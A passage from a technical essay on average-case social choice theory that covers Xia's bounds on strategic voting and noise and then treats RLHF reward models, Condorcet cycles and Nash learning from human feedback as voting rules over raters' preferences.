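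The argument for strategy-proofness starts from a narrow cycle, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, all by fewer than √n votes. Suppose the rule elects a, and voters who rank b over c over a switch to c over b over a, in batches of B. After at most √n of them have switched, c beats both a and b and is the Condorcet winner. If the rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion, c must now win, so a must have stopped winning at this step or an earlier one. The batch that switched at that step ranked a last, so its members gained by lying. If the rule had elected b or c at the start, a different group could have gained in the same way.

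Each such chain of profiles has about √n/B steps and contains at least one violation, so violations make up at least about B/√n of its profiles. Xia then counted how many chains can run through any one profile, to rule out that they all share the same few violations. For participation, he scaled up an existing proof with four alternatives in the same way.

The bound shrinks at the usual rate of n<sup>−1/2</sup> for a single voter, but it does not shrink for a group of about √n voters, which is 1,000 people, or 0.1%, in an electorate of a million. Together with the result of Flanigan and colleagues on smaller groups, this makes √n a threshold. Under standard rules, groups that grow more slowly than √n almost never have any influence, while groups of about √n voters have a constant chance of influence in the adversary's worst case.

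The bound also leaves little reason to look for a better rule. Several established rules that always elect the Condorcet winner already match it for strategy-proofness with groups of every size up to √n, and for participation with single voters. These rules include Copeland and minimax, which elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

A rate of n<sup>−1/2</sup> may still be too slow if each failure does a lot of harm. In one of Xia's examples, a violation leads to a new vote, which takes up some of everyone's time. If the probability is exactly 1/√n, an electorate of 10,000 will cast 100 extra ballots on average, and an electorate of a million will cast 1,000. The expected total time lost therefore grows with the electorate, even though failures become rarer. The expected time lost per voter falls in this example, but it would not if everybody complained publicly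 about the result and everybody else had to read the complaints.

Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, found a case in which the two effects balance. They studied plurality with three alternatives, where voters can keep changing their votes until nobody gains from another change. They assumed a restricted distribution of preferences in which two alternatives are equally popular and ahead of the third. The changes can alter the winner only near a tie, yet their expected effect on the voters' total welfare, which can be a gain or a loss depending on the distribution, stays roughly constant as n grows. The expected effect per voter therefore shrinks towards zero.

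### When drastic changes of opinion are rare

All these rates hold the number of alternatives and the level of noise fixed while n grows. Flanigan and colleagues argued that this hides a serious problem. Small shocks may lead a voter to swap two similar candidates, but they hardly ever turn a ranking upside down. Strictly positive noise requires every reversal to have some minimum probability p, and the general bounds on how fast failures fade are proportional to

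$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n\;p^{3/2}}.$$

If p falls to a tenth of its value, the same guarantee requires a thousand times as many voters. Under Mallows noise with six alternatives and φ = 0.1, a voter reverses their whole ranking with probability about 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. The expression above then drops below one only with more than 10<sup>45</sup> voters.

This problem might have come from the proofs rather than the elections themselves, so Flanigan and colleagues analysed Mallows noise directly, without using p. They found that the problem disappeared for some rules but was real for others. The table gives the number of voters needed to make ties unlikely from any starting profile, ignoring constant factors. The last column shows how this number changes with six alternatives when φ falls from 1/5 to 1/10.

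| Rule | Voters needed | Effect of halving φ |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | More than m<sup>5</sup>/φ is enough | Twice as many are enough |
| Borda | More than m<sup>6</sup>/φ is enough | Twice as many are enough |
| Minimax | At least 1/(mφ<sup>⌊m/2⌋</sup>) | At least 8 times as many |
| Veto | At least 1/φ<sup>m−2</sup> | At least 16 times as many |

The requirement is polynomial in m for plurality and Borda but exponential for minimax and veto. Flanigan and colleagues found the same division for strategic voting by groups.

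The proof for veto shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that all voters have a and b in their top two places. Under veto, the two stay tied unless a voter ranks one of them last, which requires that alternative to drop at least m − 2 places. The probability that a given voter does this is at most φ<sup>m−2</sup>, so the probability of a tie is at least 1 − nφ<sup>m−2</sup>. With six alternatives, φ = 0.1 and 1,000 voters, that is at least 90%. Now suppose that half of these voters start with a first and the other half with b first, and that the same noisy ballots are counted by plurality. Each voter's first choice changes about 10% of the time, often enough that the probability of a tie is only about 2%.

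Xia considers strict positivity a mild assumption because many classical models satisfy it, including the Mallows model and random utility models, in which voters rank the alternatives by scores that contain random errors. He is right about the Mallows model and about random utility models whose errors have no upper limit. This establishes that his theorems apply, but not that they describe electorates of a realistic size, and Flanigan and colleagues found their counterexamples in a model that he cites. In the veto example, the noise is strictly positive and the tie eventually becomes unlikely as the electorate grows, but even among 10,000 voters, only about one ballot on average puts a or b last. Xia's optimism is better supported for plurality and Borda, although the guarantees still don't come close to covering small groups. With six alternatives and φ = 0.1, m<sup>5</sup>/φ is already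 about 78,000, which is sufficient but, judging by the 2% above, probably much larger than necessary.

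## Pooling human feedback on language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The language model's developer fits a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, to all these choices together, and then trains the language model towards responses that score highly. When raters disagree about what makes a response good, fitting the reward model settles the disagreement, so it works as a voting rule. Xia has written little about RLHF, so most of the implications of his theorems for it have to be inferred.

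### The voting rule inside the reward model

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a rater prefers response y to response z with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}},$$

where r is the score, and it picks the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1.1 points means odds of about three to one.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gave a short proof that this fit ranks responses by the Borda rule, provided that the data cover every pair equally and each response can take any score. Let p(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero, which gives

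$$\sum_{z\neq y} p(y,z)\;=\;\sum_{z\neq y}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

The left side is the average number of rivals that raters place below y, which is its Borda score per rater. The right side is the model's prediction of that number, and it is larger for responses that the model scores higher. So the model's scores rank the responses in Borda order. Ernst Zermelo used this equation in 1929 to rate players in tournaments.

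Suppose three raters rank three responses as in Condorcet's example, one ranking a over b over c, another b over c over a, and the third c over a over b. All three responses have the same Borda score, so the model scores them equally and predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one each time. A large group of raters who tossed coins would produce the same scores and the same likelihood per comparison, so a developer who looks only at the fit cannot tell that there was a cycle.

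In practice raters compare only some of the pairs. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) pointed out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that the choice of pairs can then decide the winner. If nobody compares a with c, the data contain two-to-one majorities for a over b and for b over c. The model matches both exactly by placing a about 0.7 points above b, and b about 0.7 points above c. It then predicts that 80% of raters prefer a to c, though two of the three prefer c. Leaving out the comparison of a with b instead makes b the winner, and leaving out b with c makes c the winner.

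The developer need not leave out a pair completely. If raters compare a with b and b with c twice as often as they compare c with a, then a comes first by 0.17 points. Training magnifies such small leads. In the standard set-up, the trained model gives response y with a probability proportional to its original probability times e<sup>βr(y)</sup>, where β sets how strongly training favours responses with higher r. With β = 10, a model that gave the three responses equally often before training would give response a 82% of the time afterwards.

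Adding a near-copy of a response can also change the winner, which is a problem because a language model can paraphrase the same answer endlessly. Suppose three of five raters prefer c to a. The developer then adds b, a paraphrase of a that everyone finds slightly worse, so three raters rank c over a over b and two rank a over b over c. Response c still beats each of the others by three to two. But a now wins 70% of its comparisons and c only 60%, so the reward model ranks a first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five rankings to show that RLHF can pass over a Condorcet winner. With many raters, this kind of violation would persist under mild noise.

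According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This makes the fit equivalent to Copeland's rule, which elects c in the example with the paraphrase but produces a three-way tie in the cycle.

A real reward model also cannot set each score independently, as the Borda result assumes. A single neural network scores every response to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) studied cases in which everyone prefers one response but the model gives the other a higher score, a mistake that no standard voting rule makes. Ge and colleagues had proved in 2024 that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of a response's features. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to simple neural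 networks of limited size. The same parameters must fit all the comparisons, so the model may get a unanimous comparison wrong if getting it right would worsen the fit elsewhere. For weighted sums, they could make the model follow unanimous preferences in an idealised case where the comparisons evenly cover all the directions in which responses' features can differ. Even then, the model could still contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

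### Few raters and endless responses

Xia's main theorems fix the number of alternatives m and let the number of voters n grow. Feedback data look more like the reverse. Dai and Fleisig (2024) noted in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that the possible responses are infinite and that only a few raters see any one of them. Xia later co-authored *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which keeps n fixed and lets m grow. It names RLHF as an application with relatively few voters and many more alternatives, but it assumes impartial culture and has no adversary.

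Lin and colleagues studied two standards for how well a set of k responses competes with every response outside it. A set is α-winning if, for every outside response, at least a share α of the raters prefer some member of the set to it. The preferred member may differ between raters. A set is α-dominating if, for every outside response, there is a single member that at least a share α of the raters prefer to it. If the number of raters is fixed and large enough, then as the number of responses grows, an α-winning set almost surely exists when α is below 1 − 1/k and almost surely does not when α is above it. For α-dominating sets, the threshold is 1/2 − 1/(2k).

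The table compares these thresholds with the ones that apply when the alternatives are fixed and the voters multiply.

| Size of set (k) | Winning, many voters | Winning, many responses | Dominating, many voters | Dominating, many responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The difference is greatest for a single response. When many voters rank a few alternatives at random, about half of them prefer any given alternative to any given rival. But when a few raters rank a vast number of responses at random, almost surely every response has some rival that all but at most one rater prefer. There is always a response that one rater prefers to every rival, because each rater has a favourite.

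The limit for larger winning sets follows from this. In any set of k responses, some member is the favourite of at least n/k raters. There is almost surely a response outside the set that all raters but one prefer to that member. About n/k raters therefore prefer this response to every response in the set, so the set's share is at most about 1 − 1/k.

Liu and colleagues studied cycles in the same limit. They say a reward model represents majority preferences if, for every pair of responses, it gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. If there are no ties, such a model exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. With a cycle, each response would have to score higher than the next and the last higher than the first, which is impossible. Without one, the majority preferences rank the responses, and any scores that decrease down the ranking represent them. The result applies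 to every kind of reward model, not only Bradley–Terry.

They then showed that cycles are almost unavoidable. Their Luce model gives each response a weight λ and generates rankings from the weights in the same way as the Plackett–Luce model, one of Xia's examples. If the weights stay between two positive bounds and there are at least three raters, the probability of a cycle is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2 m},$$

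where the constants depend on the bounds and on the number of raters. Equal weights give the simplest case, which is impartial culture. Divide 300 responses into 100 groups of three. With three raters, each group has a 5.6% chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that no group contains one is only 0.3%.

A cycle among some of the responses may be harmless. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, so the best response is not in doubt. In their model, though, the probability that such a Condorcet winner exists also falls, roughly as m<sup>−1/2</sup> with three raters and as 1/m with any even number of at least four.

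The bounds on the weights matter a great deal. Suppose one response is correct and has 1,000 times the weight of each rival, so that a rater prefers it to any given rival 99.9% of the time. Among 100 responses, at least two of three raters will rank it first about 98% of the time. It would more likely than not remain the Condorcet winner until it had hundreds of thousands of rivals.

Another problem is that the cycles arise only because there are so few raters. In the Luce model, all raters share the same weights, and each prefers y to z with probability λ<sub>y</sub>/(λ<sub>y</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub>), which is the Bradley–Terry model with r = log λ. So majorities in the population from which the raters come follow the weights, and a reward model represents them exactly. With the responses fixed and the weights unequal, adding raters would remove the cycles, as Xia's theorem on cycles predicts.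 The cycles are real if the few raters are the only people who count, but if they stand in for millions of users, the cycles are sampling error and a reward model should smooth them out. It misrepresents the users only if their own majorities form a cycle, which can't happen in this model.

The practical question is then how often real majorities form cycles. Halpern and colleagues noted that RLHF has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree, which random rankings do not capture. Pásztor and colleagues found cycles on 57% of prompts in an experiment with 20 responses per prompt, but they used five reward models as voters instead of people. The models were trained to judge helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Even so, the majority preferences from five random rankings of 20 responses would contain about 79 three-way cycles on average, whereas 43% of these prompts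 had no cycle of any length. To measure the rate for people, researchers would need several raters to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt.

### Mixing responses

Liu and colleagues favour an alternative to reward models called Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced. It uses a model that predicts, for any two responses, how likely a rater is to prefer the first. Two language models then play a game in which each tries to produce the response that raters prefer. Training aims for the policy π (a rule for choosing responses, possibly at random) that does best against its strongest opponent:

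$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\Pr(\pi \text{ produces the preferred response against } \pi').$$

With the three-rater cycle, the solution is to give each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the three groups instead make up 40%, 35% and 25% of raters, the model gives response a 50% of the time, b 20% and c 30%. The mixture wins at least half the time on average against any single response, which no single response in a cycle can do. Social choice theorists have long known this method as maximal lotteries.

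Halpern and colleagues also describe an advantage of Nash learning in welfare, meaning the raters' average satisfaction. When raters nearly always choose the response they like better, the worst-case welfare loss from a Bradley–Terry reward model is at least about twice that from Nash learning. No method that uses only anonymous comparisons has a better worst-case guarantee than Nash learning.

Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it helps minorities only when the majorities form a cycle. If 51% of raters share a favourite, the fully trained model always gives that response, whatever the other 49% prefer.

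Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers are undesirable where users need consistency. They train a model to give a first response and then to improve on it when asked. When the preferences of three equal groups form a cycle, such a model can give all three responses in turn, so every user sees their favourite within three tries. Three random draws would include a given user's favourite only 70% of the time.

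### Xia's assumptions and feedback data

Raters' noise may not be independent, because raters may share habits that have little to do with quality, such as the liking for long or flattering answers that Dai and Fleisig mention. If such a habit counts as part of the underlying preferences, the theorems describe what biased raters want. Treating each comparison as a separate voter makes the noise even less independent, because one person's comparisons are related.

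The assumption of strictly positive noise is easy to accept for a single pair of responses, since the Bradley–Terry model gives both answers some probability, but it is much harder to accept for complete rankings. With m responses, the least likely ranking has a probability of at most 1/m!, which falls towards zero as m grows, and convergence can be extremely slow well before that limit.

Raters also rarely give complete rankings, but Xia's main lemma works for any finite list of possible votes. With three responses, a vote could be one of the six possible answers to a randomly chosen pairwise comparison. A cycle is still defined by strict inequalities between counts, so the lemma should still apply.

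The hardest assumption to meet is that everyone votes on the same question. Feedback data consist of many prompts, each with its own responses. Pásztor and colleagues used a collection of 11,826 dialogues. If a developer gathers more data by adding prompts, the number of raters per prompt does not grow, so theorems about large n do not help. The result that small groups almost never have influence in large electorates therefore does not rule out influence by a single rater. If three raters judge a pair of responses and the other two are independently equally likely to choose either one, the third decides the majority half the time.

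Xia's setting fits much better when many people rank a short, fixed list, such as four draft rules for how a model should discuss elections. His theorem on cycles then applies, and the risk of a cycle depends on how the public's underlying preferences are divided.

### From impossibility to design

The early debate was about Arrow's theorem. In 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied the theorem to RLHF in a paper subtitled *Fundamental Limitations and Policy Implications*. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues drew a more constructive lesson in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). In their view, a designer who wants to avoid dictatorship has to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, and many reasonable methods then become available. The choice of method can change the winner. In their example with 23 voters and three alternatives, three well-known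 methods elect three different winners. They also suggested choosing several answers and showing them to the user as a list, which is close to what Lin and colleagues' sets of k responses would allow.

Dai and Fleisig warned against concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input cannot work, since the properties worth having depend on the decision. Resolvability, for example, matters little when the goal is to score responses rather than name one winner. The ANR impossibility therefore matters much less for language models, which can give tied answers equally often. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, agree with Xia that worst-case results can rule out methods that do well on realistic data. They add that worst-case guarantees can also be too optimistic, because methods may fail when the data change or people adapt strategically.

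Dai and Fleisig thought strategic behaviour was a less pressing concern with so many alternatives, but Conitzer and colleagues took it more seriously. If two raters give a response 6 out of 10, a third who thinks it deserves a 3 can enter 0 and pull the average down from 5 to 4. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) showed that some methods remove the incentive to lie and still follow the raters whenever they all have the same preferences. One method picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences, so a rater who is picked can only lose by having lied. Another holds a separate vote on each pair of responses the model will have to choose between.

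Neither method contradicts the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the first uses chance and the second settles each choice between two responses separately. But the proofs assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of a response and adds up across the model's choices. This rules out raters who care how two answers fit together, for example whether the model takes the same position in both.
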